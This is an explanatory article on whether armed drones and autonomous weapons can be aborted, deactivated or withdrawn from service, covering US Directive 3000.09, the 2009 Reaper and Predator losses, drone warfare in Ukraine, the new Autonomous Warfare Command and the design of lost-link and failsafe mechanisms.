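# Whether armed unmanned systems, once built into military command, can be switched off or withdrawn

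## What it means to switch off or withdraw an armed unmanned system

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard. A crew may steer it from a distance over a radio or satellite link, or its own software may steer it for part or all of a mission. For example, a crew on the ground, sometimes on another continent, steers the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that flies for many hours and carries missiles. Armed forces have flown armed drones since the early 2000s. More recently, the number of these drones has grown, and armed forces have worked to connect them to the people, networks and software through which commanders run the rest of a force.

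Whether anyone can stop an armed unmanned system once it is in action is a separate question from whether a force that has reorganised itself around such systems can give them up, though people often call both "switching off". A missile in flight has to be stopped by radio signal within seconds, whereas an army that withdraws a type of drone has to change its budgets, training and contracts.

### Command, autonomy and the loop

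Command and control means the people, procedures, networks and software through which a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing. Air University's *command and control terms of reference*, a guide from the US Air Force's teaching institution, separates the two terms, following American military doctrine. Command is the lawful authority to give subordinates their missions. Control is the direction then sent to the forces to convey the commander's decisions and intent. An officer who assigns a Reaper crew a stretch of road to watch is exercising command, and the radio call that later moves the crew elsewhere is control. Stopping a weapon takes both, because forces may ignore an order from someone without authority and cannot receive one without a working channel.

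The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording may change soon. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote in June that a presidential memorandum had ordered an update within 90 days, but no new text had appeared in public by early December.

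Outlook India (2026) described a probable example, a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation that the magazine summarised, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then appears to have picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. This account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and a forensic examination of the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

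Much of the debate sorts weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Ukraine's defence ministry describes one such weapon, an interceptor drone that guides itself to an incoming enemy drone after an operator selects the target and gives the command to engage. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the attack or can intervene. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on the radar transmitters it detects.

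The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these labels to the directive's categories, which run from "semi-autonomous" (in the loop) through "operator-supervised" (on the loop) to full autonomy. The labels are not agreed legal classes. One machine can move between them, since the directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

The labels describe how a target is chosen, not whether the weapon can be stopped. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its target with no further help from the person who fired it, yet the Congressional Research Service classes it as human in the loop because a person picked the target. The U.S. Department of Defense describes such munitions as relying on tactics and procedures to make it likely that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in view are the ones the operator chose. That control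 comes before launch. A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets, but by definition its designers must give the operator a way to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By these definitions, the more autonomous weapon can be the easier one to stop.

A human's choice of target can also become outdated before the weapons arrive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and finds no clear answer in the directive. Stopping the swarm poses a more basic problem. A person did choose the target, but for that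 person's judgement to affect the attack again, somebody would have to learn that the tanks had scattered and still be able to contact the drones.

### Three acts that share a name

The most limited way to switch off or withdraw an armed unmanned system is to break off a single attack. The operator or the officer who approved the strike has seconds to give the order. The weapon must still be able to receive a signal and turn away after launch, and it needs somewhere harmless to go. A crew guiding a missile with a laser, for example, can move the laser spot onto empty ground. The crew cannot redirect a drone once it switches to last-mile autonomy, in which software steers it for the final seconds, without a radio link, onto a target a person has chosen.

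Deactivating a platform, or a group of them, means putting it into a state in which it cannot use force. This takes anywhere from seconds to hours. A crew can deactivate its own drone, but the order to deactivate the drones of a dozen units has to come from whoever is running the operation. Somebody must also know which machines are out and where they are, every machine must be within reach of a signal, and each one's engine, controls and navigation must keep working long enough for it to get somewhere safe. A robotic ground vehicle can halt where it is, but an aircraft that cuts its engine comes down, so deactivating a Reaper hours away from its base requires a flight home, a landing, and a ground crew to make the missiles safe.

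Withdrawal is the removal of a type of weapon, or of the software it depends on, from a force that has been using it. It takes months to years. A defence minister or service chief orders it, or a legislature forces it by ending funding. Radio links hardly matter to withdrawal. The force must have another way to do the weapon's job, whether the earlier method or a replacement. This requires other equipment, people with the skill to use it, and plans that do not assume the weapon is available. The government must also be able to get out of its contracts.

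Software makes it less clear who gives that last order, because a private supplier may share that power. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a dispute in which the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, each claimed a say over what the company's software could do. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026.

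Official language tends to cover disengaging or deactivating a system, but not withdrawing it. One of the ethical principles in Directive 3000.09, for example, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An air force that can recall all its drones at short notice might still be unable to withdraw them from service because it cannot fight without them.

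### The steps of a stop order

A stop order is an instruction to break off an attack or shut a system down. Other steps have to happen before and after it is sent. For a remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper, the whole process takes seven steps, in sequence.

1. Someone notices the fault. The crew knows the drone mostly through what the drone sends back: video, position, the state of its systems. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, false signals and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, and some of these can leave the picture on the screen looking normal.
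2. Someone decides to stop. The crew has to judge that the fault is real and that stopping is better than carrying on, when stopping may cost an aircraft or leave troops on the ground without cover.
3. That person obtains authority. A crew can usually hold its own fire. Destroying an aircraft worth millions, or grounding every drone in a sector, is a decision for someone more senior, whom the crew must first find and brief.
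4. The order goes out. This needs a working transmitter and a clear path to the drone, often by way of a satellite, through whatever jamming the enemy has put up.
5. The drone receives the order and authenticates it, which means checking that the signal comes from its own side. If the check is too strict, or the drone holds an outdated code, it rejects a genuine order. If the check is too loose, an enemy can shut the drone down.
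6. The drone complies. Its computers and control surfaces must still work, and its software must put the stop order ahead of whatever else it is doing.
7. The drone reaches a safe physical state, on the ground with its weapons safe, or at the least down in a place where it hurts nobody.

Because the steps run in series, the chance that all seven work is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇, where p₁ is the chance that the first step works, p₂ is the chance that the second works given that the first did, and so on. If, for illustration, each step works 95 times in 100, the product is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent; at 99 times in 100, it is about 93 per cent. The delays add up, and their sum has to be shorter than the time left before the harm, so a stop order that takes forty seconds cannot stop a weapon thirty seconds from its target, even if every step works.

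The loss of a Reaper over Afghanistan shows that operators can notice a fault in an armed drone and act on it without the aircraft responding. The Reaper was on a combat mission on 13 September 2009 when its operators lost what the Air Force calls positive control. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains positive control as the ability to establish a connection and send control inputs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), drawing on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the operators tried repeatedly to regain control and failed, while the armed drone headed for the border with Tajikistan. An Air Force spokesman told Harwood at the time that he would not speculate about the cause. Operators who have lost the connection may be unable to tell whether an order was never sent, never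 arrived, or was received but not carried out.

An F-15E fighter ended the flight from outside the chain. It took off from Bagram Airfield as a last resort and fired a missile at the Reaper, which hit a mountainside in a remote part of northern Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property. Shooting the drone down required no link to it, but it did require a fighter within reach and enough time to send it, and the target was a single aircraft over empty country. There would be no time to send a fighter after a drone half a minute away from the wrong building, and stopping a group of fifty would require many fighters.

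A Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had failed differently that April. The U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that the aircraft lost its return link, the channel that carries data from the drone to its ground station. Without that channel, a crew cannot see what the drone is doing, so it cannot reliably notice a fault or confirm that an order took effect. Designers therefore program lost-link behaviour, a response to a broken connection such as flying back to base. This Predator instead crashed with a Hellfire missile aboard, and nobody recovered the wreckage until the next day. The crash stopped the aircraft but did not leave it in a safe physical state, because the missile was still in the wreckage.

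Two accidents from 2009 don't show how often links fail today, but they involved about the most favourable kind of system for a stop order, a single large aircraft with a crew assigned to watch it. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody watching each engagement, so a problem would take longer to notice. There may also be no link for sending a stop order. The Congressional Research Service says the expected advantage of such weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or an enemy has cut them off, but those conditions can also block stop orders.

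### Where opinion divides

People draw four different conclusions from these facts. Some argue that commanders can keep the power to stop these weapons, provided that armed forces do the design work, testing and training that policies such as Directive 3000.09 require. Others argue that a stop control is a weakness in war, because the enemy can try to jam or imitate whatever lets a commander halt a weapon. A third group is concerned with the whole force rather than the single weapon, and warns of entrenchment, in which a system becomes hard to remove because people, plans, contracts and other systems depend on it. The Pentagon is now setting up an entire Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. Those who favour a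 ban argue that nobody should field a weapon that nobody can stop, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules against autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, although governments still dispute which weapons fall into that category.

The disagreement is over four questions. The first is whether a stop order would arrive in time. Some trust stop controls, while others expect the enemy, or the speed of events, to defeat them. The second, which matters just as much, is whether people would give the order. A perfect link doesn't help if the operator has stopped paying attention or trusts the machine over their own doubts. The third is whether a force can do without the system, since otherwise it can withdraw the system only in theory. The fourth is whether outsiders can check that a weapon has a working failsafe, a built-in feature that makes it harmless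 when it detects a fault, a limit or a lost connection. If they can't, a treaty requiring failsafes would depend on trusting each government's claims.

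## How armed unmanned systems are joined to military command today

Armed forces connect an unmanned system to command at four levels. A crew or pilot directs the machine through its controls. A network and targeting software link it to other machines and to headquarters. A fighting unit uses it in battle, and an institution pays for it, trains people to use it and decides whether to keep it. Software now does much of the steering and searching for targets. People still approve most attacks and make nearly all the decisions about units, money and careers.

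### The aircraft and its controls

The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets that need far less steering than a Reaper. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing them to fly alongside crewed fighters. In October 2026 the Air Force announced that the pilot of an F-22 fighter had directed one of them, the YFQ-44A, in flight. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot decided what a single jet should do and sent it broad tactical instructions, which software aboard the jet turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. A Reaper crew does much of this work by hand.

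The test involved one uncrewed jet and no real enemy, so it is weak evidence of how well a pilot could supervise several of them in a fight. A pilot who gives broad instructions also knows less about what the jet will do next than a Reaper crew knows about its drone, and must fly a fighter at the same time. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that a YFQ-44A carried out its first live-fire test in July, a strike on a simulated target beyond the line of sight.

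On 17 June the Air Force ordered two competing designs into production: the YFQ-44A, from the American defence company Anduril, and the YFQ-42A, from General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* put the plan at more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, at a target price of about $30 million each, roughly a third the price of an F-35 fighter. Stassis reported a later and larger goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and a fleet of 1,000 overall. At the target price, 1,000 jets would cost about $30 billion. By late September the Air Force had received only its first two aircraft, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, for experiments on how to use them with crewed jets. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the House committee's bill would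 cut nearly $137 million from the programme's research and development funding.

The Pentagon has separated the software that flies these jets from the aircraft. It uses an open standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that one company's software can run on another company's aircraft. It is holding a competition among software suppliers while the aircraft go into production. In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, and the YFQ-44A flew with Hivemind, from Shield AI. The YFQ-44A has also switched mid-flight between Hivemind and Anduril's own program, Lattice. According to Hindustan Times, this separation lets the Air Force load new tactics as a software update without changing the aircraft.

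This should make one kind of withdrawal easier, since the Air Force could drop a supplier's software and keep the jet. It also makes the stop order a little more complicated, because whichever program is controlling the jet when a pilot tells it to break off has to respond correctly. The Air Force therefore needs to test the order with every combination of program and aircraft it intends to fly.

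Operators usually do more of the work with the small attack drones that Russia and Ukraine use in huge numbers, doing all the flying until onboard software takes over for the final approach to the target.

### Shared networks and targeting software

A drone also collects information that people far from its crew can use. The best-known American software for processing that information came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the volume of drone video. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes Maven as a pilot project with leading technology companies, which trained software to recognise vehicles, buildings and other objects in the footage.

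Maven has since grown into a system for managing targets. It gathers satellite images, drone video and other sensor data, and marks the objects its software recognises on a shared map. A user checks the image behind a detection and, if it seems right, nominates the object as a target. The system then helps staff match the target with a weapon that can reach it, and passes the details to the unit that will attack. People still have to judge whether the object really is a missile launcher, for example, whether the law and their orders permit an attack, and whether to fire. Because the software mislabels some objects, avoiding mistaken attacks depends heavily on how carefully people check.

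A headquarters that switched off Maven would lose a fast way of finding targets but keep all its weapons, because Maven does not fly drones or launch missiles. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) announced in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* a project to bring more AI into choosing targets and into battle management, which means tracking forces and giving them tasks. The department's AI office leads the project with several regional headquarters, including those for the Pacific and Latin America.

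Ukraine has built a similar arrangement during the war. Its Avengers software searches drone and camera footage for enemy equipment and sends the results to Delta, the system Ukrainian commanders use to follow the battle. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets in a week, or about one every 50 seconds. Avengers does not fire weapons. People confirm the targets, decide which ones deserve scarce munitions and judge whether an attack might escalate the fighting. Many people share this work, but at that pace they can still have very little time for each decision.

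Machines on the front line increasingly send data to these networks as well as receiving commands from them. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), slides from the office that adds autonomy to the Army's weapons programmes, describes robotic sentries with cameras and acoustic sensors that send automated alerts to the command system. It also describes drones and ground robots that map enemy radio and radar signals and send the results for "rapid target development". The office wants these machines to share control networks and software. Russian forces have gone further in one respect by using mesh networks since 2025, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, so that a drone carries part of the link on which others depend.

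Switching off a networked machine affects the forces that rely on it. A commander who deactivates a faulty robotic sentry also loses its alerts, and removing a relay drone from a mesh may disconnect drones that are working properly. A single fault in shared software can also appear in every unit that uses it. That makes testing more important, yet the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's AI programme, says the department has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

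### Inside the fighting units

Ukraine and Russia both formed drone organisations at the level of a military service before the United States announced its own command (Ryan, 2026, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*). Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, led by Robert Brovdi, stand alongside the army, navy and air force, although ordinary brigades also fly their own drones.

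These drones now do much of the killing. Officials cited by The Cipher Brief say that by the end of 2025 drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed in Ukraine. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. The two figures measure different things, since a destroyed target may be an empty truck. Drones also film many of their own hits, which may make those hits easier to count than artillery hits. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, drones are one of Ukraine's main weapons.

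Ukraine has started to use robots in positions that infantry used to hold. In late 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in a row, which Ukrainian officials called a first in modern warfare. Operators controlled the robots from safe locations, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours. Ukraine has a strong reason to continue. Its frontline units are at only 50 to 60 per cent of full strength, and some are as low as 30 per cent, so commanders who withdrew the robots would need infantry they do not have.

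Russia's best-known drone unit, Rubicon, has worsened the shortage by hunting the people who fly Ukraine's drones. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. It also reports that pressure in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had seized territory, became so severe that Ukrainian forces eventually withdrew. These are among the worst cases. Other Russian forces were also fighting in Kursk, so it is hard to say how much Rubicon contributed to the withdrawal.

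The losses have affected how Ukraine plans to control its drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He first wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately wants the drones to fly and fight autonomously. Moving operators back protects them, but a stop order would then have to pass through a longer chain of radio and internet links to reach the weapon.

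China has said less about how it organises its drones. Its armed forces call their current modernisation drive "intelligentisation". In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones and said that a single soldier controlled them. A researcher from China's National University of Defence Technology said that an algorithm lets the drones plan their own flight paths when an enemy jams them. Hindustan Times notes that these claims are unverified, and a staged broadcast is poor evidence of what a unit could do in combat. If one soldier does control the swarm, the soldier must be giving orders to the group rather than to each drone, because looking at 200 drones for one minute each would take more than three hours.

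The US Army has chosen to spread drones across its existing units. In 2026 it closed an experimental drone battalion of about 600 soldiers in Europe, less than a year after launching it. Members of Congress from both parties objected and asked how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of American land forces in Europe and Africa, said the Army prefers "to decentralize; to accelerate learning across all units" (Military Times, *LaNeve to industry*, 2026). The Army aims to give one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets, to squads of around nine soldiers. It could close the battalion with one decision, but taking drones away from every squad would mean retraining much of the Army.

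Larger experiments are to follow. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists what each of the Army's corps, its largest field formations, will try out:

- I Corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous boats.
- III Corps will test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company.
- V Corps will test an autonomous company for breaching obstacles such as minefields.
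- XVIII Airborne Corps will test companies of autonomous aircraft for surveillance and for carrying loads.

The Eighth Army, in South Korea, will pair crewed helicopters with drones. Its attack pilots will directly control the drones' sensors to find targets over the horizon, which gives the pilots an extra task. These are all plans, and the Army still has to work out how much the software will do in each company.

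### Budgets, careers and a new command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer. The United States runs its military operations through 11 combatant commands, most of which cover a region of the world. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that AutoWarCom would instead cover a mission, as U.S. Cyber Command does, and would have its own personnel, budget and power to buy equipment. The one-year effort to set it up is called Project Agincourt. Hegseth chose the name because he believes that cheap, precise weapons now threaten expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles, much as English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in heavy armour at Agincourt in 1415.

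Under Hegseth's memo, AutoWarCom would "integrate Service-provided forces in support of geographic combatant commanders". The regional commanders would therefore still direct the fighting, and an order to stop a group of drones in the Pacific would presumably come from the Pacific headquarters. AutoWarCom would have more influence over which systems the forces buy and keep. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create its own component of the new command.

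A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems is responsible for this work for now. Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. According to a legal briefing in the National Law Review, the office can recommend where the armed forces should move their money, work with the services on personnel and units, and try out a new way of buying weapons. The services keep control of most of the spending. In a 19 October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promised that the Pentagon would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They want each regional command to choose its own mix of systems.

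That promise concerns individual products. West and Strasiser also wrote that their goal is "a system built to adapt at scale" and that no particular drone matters to them. A force built this way could probably replace a disappointing drone within months. Giving up armed drones altogether would be harder, because the budget, staff and careers would still depend on having them.

Under a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the project's staff were to instruct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December, and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law, as Trump did with U.S. Space Command in 2019, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget and buying powers might need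 legislation. But Vincent writes that the command itself needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does nothing, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The Army was the first of the services to act. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, and within two weeks the Army had renamed an existing headquarters to fill the role. Telle's order also puts one office in charge of buying the Army's most important autonomous systems. He wants several types, including artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats, in service by fiscal year 2028. Planners must work out how to fit such machines into at least six kinds of unit, including armour, aviation and engineers. Every unit that can use them is to get specialist posts for enlisted drone operators (code 15X) and warrant officer robotics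 technicians (390A). These posts are one way entrenchment can begin, because the career of a soldier who trains as a 390A depends on the Army keeping its robots.

In June, before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a rival plan for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command into its version of the annual defence bill. Ukraine's separate drone service partly inspired the plan, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). The committee says in its summary that the bill permits the command, so the Pentagon could decline to create it. Like AutoWarCom, it would have a four-star commander, a budget line, dedicated careers and a component in each service, but it would have narrower buying powers. The bill would also require a review process for autonomous weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye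 Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

Under the senators' plan, the command would also hand part of its job, preparing unmanned forces, back to the services "sometime in the future", a committee staff member told reporters (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). The staff had studied the failure of Replicator, a Biden administration programme to field large numbers of drones quickly. In their view, the Pentagon had bought drones without working out how to turn them into trained forces that regional commanders could use. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025 and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under which the effort to buy drones continued and soon became much larger.

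How much funding for these systems grows depends on Congress. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 240 times the roughly $226 million it had previously received. Inside Government Contracts (2026) counted about $74 billion for all drone and counter-drone items in the budget, including the group's request. The administration wanted to pass $53.6 billion of drone money, apparently most of the group's request, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Senate appropriators offered far less in their regular spending bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the group.

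By early December the administration was in a weak position to get the rest. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had given discouraging signals about the new command, and reconciliation no longer appeared viable. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and were due to take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that Congress would fund the Pentagon for the whole year through a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at the previous year's level and prevents new programmes from starting.

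## The case that commanders can keep the power to stop these systems

Defence ministries that buy autonomous weapons, and many engineers who build safety systems for aircraft, think a commander can keep the power to stop a weapon however much of the flying its software does. They treat a stop control as something to design into the machine, like the brakes on a lorry. Testers can then measure how well the control works, and an armed force can make using it part of a commander's job.

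On this view, a designer need not rely on one stop order getting through. If an order has to pass through seven steps, and each works 95 times in 100, it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a drone leaving its permitted area also has two backups, an onboard boundary check that turns it back and a separate radio receiver that can cut its engine. If each backup works 95 times in 100, and the order and the backups fail independently, all three would fail about once in 1,300 such flights (0.30 × 0.05 × 0.05). Independence is a big assumption, though, because jamming could block both radio links. That would leave only the boundary check, and the chance of failure would rise to 1 in 20. The case is therefore strongest for limits built into the weapon.

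### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon without a working link can't get that input, so it must stop before it exceeds those limits.

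The 2012 text limited time but not area. A drone that flies at 100 km/h can reach anything within 33 km in 20 minutes, so a time limit alone leaves a large area exposed. Neither version sets numbers, so the directive would permit a window of 20 minutes or two days if it fitted the commander's intentions.

The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off, and controls that show the state of the system. Most weapons that choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that programmers can change the software fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. Stopping a weapon depends on command as well as engineering, because the military services must certify that operators have the right training, and regional commanders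 must use each weapon in the way its designers and testers intended.

In its 2012 policy, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that when communications degrade or fail, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions "communications degradation" only in a definition, as one possible cause of failure.

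The practical change may be small. Under both versions, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would normally need senior approval. But the 2012 version gave designers a plain rule for a failed link, which they now have to work out from the definitions. Neither version specifies whether a drone that has lost contact should fly home, land or destroy itself.

The Pentagon also became more cautious about what its testing and training could achieve. In 2012 it said these measures "will ensure" that weapons work as intended and keep to their time limits, but in 2023 it said they will "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Safety engineers would probably find the newer wording more honest, since no test can guarantee how a machine will behave in every battle. The Pentagon also added in 2023 that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk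 "by never engaging targets". Breaking Defense reported that the revision, which lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive does not cover mines, which can stay dangerous for decades, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude targeting software like Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. The duties to test and deactivate would then also apply to programs that help choose targets but do not steer any weapon.

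### Principles, a memorandum and a bill

The American commitment to a stop control dates back to February 2020, when the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", is the source of the directive's line about disengaging or deactivating systems that show unintended behaviour. Under it, engineers should also build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. NATO included almost the same principle, called "governability", in its 2021 AI strategy.

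The United States then took the idea to other governments. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, had more than 50 endorsing states by the end of 2024, not including Russia or China. The declaration is not legally binding. It gives disengaging or deactivating a system as one example of how a state might respond when something goes wrong.

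These three texts tie the power to stop a system to unintended behaviour, but a commander would also need a way to stop a weapon that is working as intended. In Tan's example of a swarm sent after a tank formation that has since scattered, the drones might do exactly what their designers intended while the commander no longer wants the attack. The same would be true of a weapon still searching for targets ten minutes after a ceasefire. Time and area limits reduce this problem but do not remove it.

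President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 uses a broader idea. It requires American security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers a commander's change of mind as well as a malfunction, but it is vague, since a corrective action could be an abort command that arrives in two seconds or a software update that arrives next month. A separate clause requires agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling AI that troops depend on.

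The memorandum also orders a yearly review of Directive 3000.09, the directive's first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS. The 90-day deadline for the first update passed on 3 September, but no text has been made public, so nobody outside the government can say how a new version would treat lost links or deactivation. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

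A later defence secretary can rewrite a directive, so some senators want the law to require a way to stop autonomous weapons. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) on 8 June. Their bill would require the defence secretary to deploy autonomous weapons so that human operators can disengage or deactivate them in cases of "unintended or illegal behavior". That would include a weapon that works as designed but breaks the law. Staff would have to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons that use AI, and each approval would expire after three years.

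The bill has a large exception. The secretary could field a weapon that no person continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress's defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. There is a reasonable argument for this, since being able to switch a weapon off doesn't make up for its hitting more civilians. But the exemption would also remove the requirement to keep a means of stopping the weapon, and the argument doesn't justify that, because a weapon nobody monitors can still have a time limit and a receiver for abort commands.

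According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the annual defence bill, with the Republican majority's agreement. The draft includes provisions for methods of intervention or termination, failsafes that let a person take manual control, and a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon. Arms Control Today described the Senate provisions' passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

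### How engineers build a stop

Most mechanisms for stopping a weapon are older than the current interest in AI. Engineers developed them for missile ranges, aircraft and factories, where a fault can also kill people.

Designers usually write lost-link behaviour as a set of states, with triggers that move the drone from one to another. The drone and its control station exchange a short signal, called a heartbeat, perhaps once a second. Links often drop for a moment, for example when a drone banks behind a hill, so the drone waits for several missed heartbeats before it reacts. The table shows a cautious design for an armed drone, with illustrative timings.

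| State | Trigger | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Heartbeats arrive | Carries out its mission and may attack within its limits |
| Hold | No heartbeat for 10 seconds | Makes its warhead safe, starts no attack, and climbs to look for a signal |
| Return | No heartbeat for 2 minutes, or low battery | Flies a stored route to a recovery or disposal point |
| Terminate | Time or area limit broken, or recovery impossible | Comes down as soon as it can with its warhead safe |

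The triggers for termination have to override everything else, or a drone in the "return" state might fly past its boundary on the way home. Designers also have to decide what the drone does when the signal comes back. In a cautious design, it stays in a safe state until an operator confirms the mission, because the situation on the ground may have changed.

A drone with time and area limits stores an end time and a boundary, and its computer keeps comparing them with its clock and position. The clock can run without any outside signal, so it is hard for an enemy to interfere with. The drone usually gets its position from satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or fake. It can instead use motion sensors to estimate how far it has moved, but their error grows with time. If the estimate could be wrong by 200 metres, the designer should draw the boundary 200 metres further in.

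A watchdog timer is a counter, separate from the main program, that the program must keep resetting. If the program freezes and stops resetting it, the counter runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or puts the drone into a safe state. This catches software that has crashed, but not software that runs smoothly while guiding the drone towards the wrong target, because that program still resets the counter on time.

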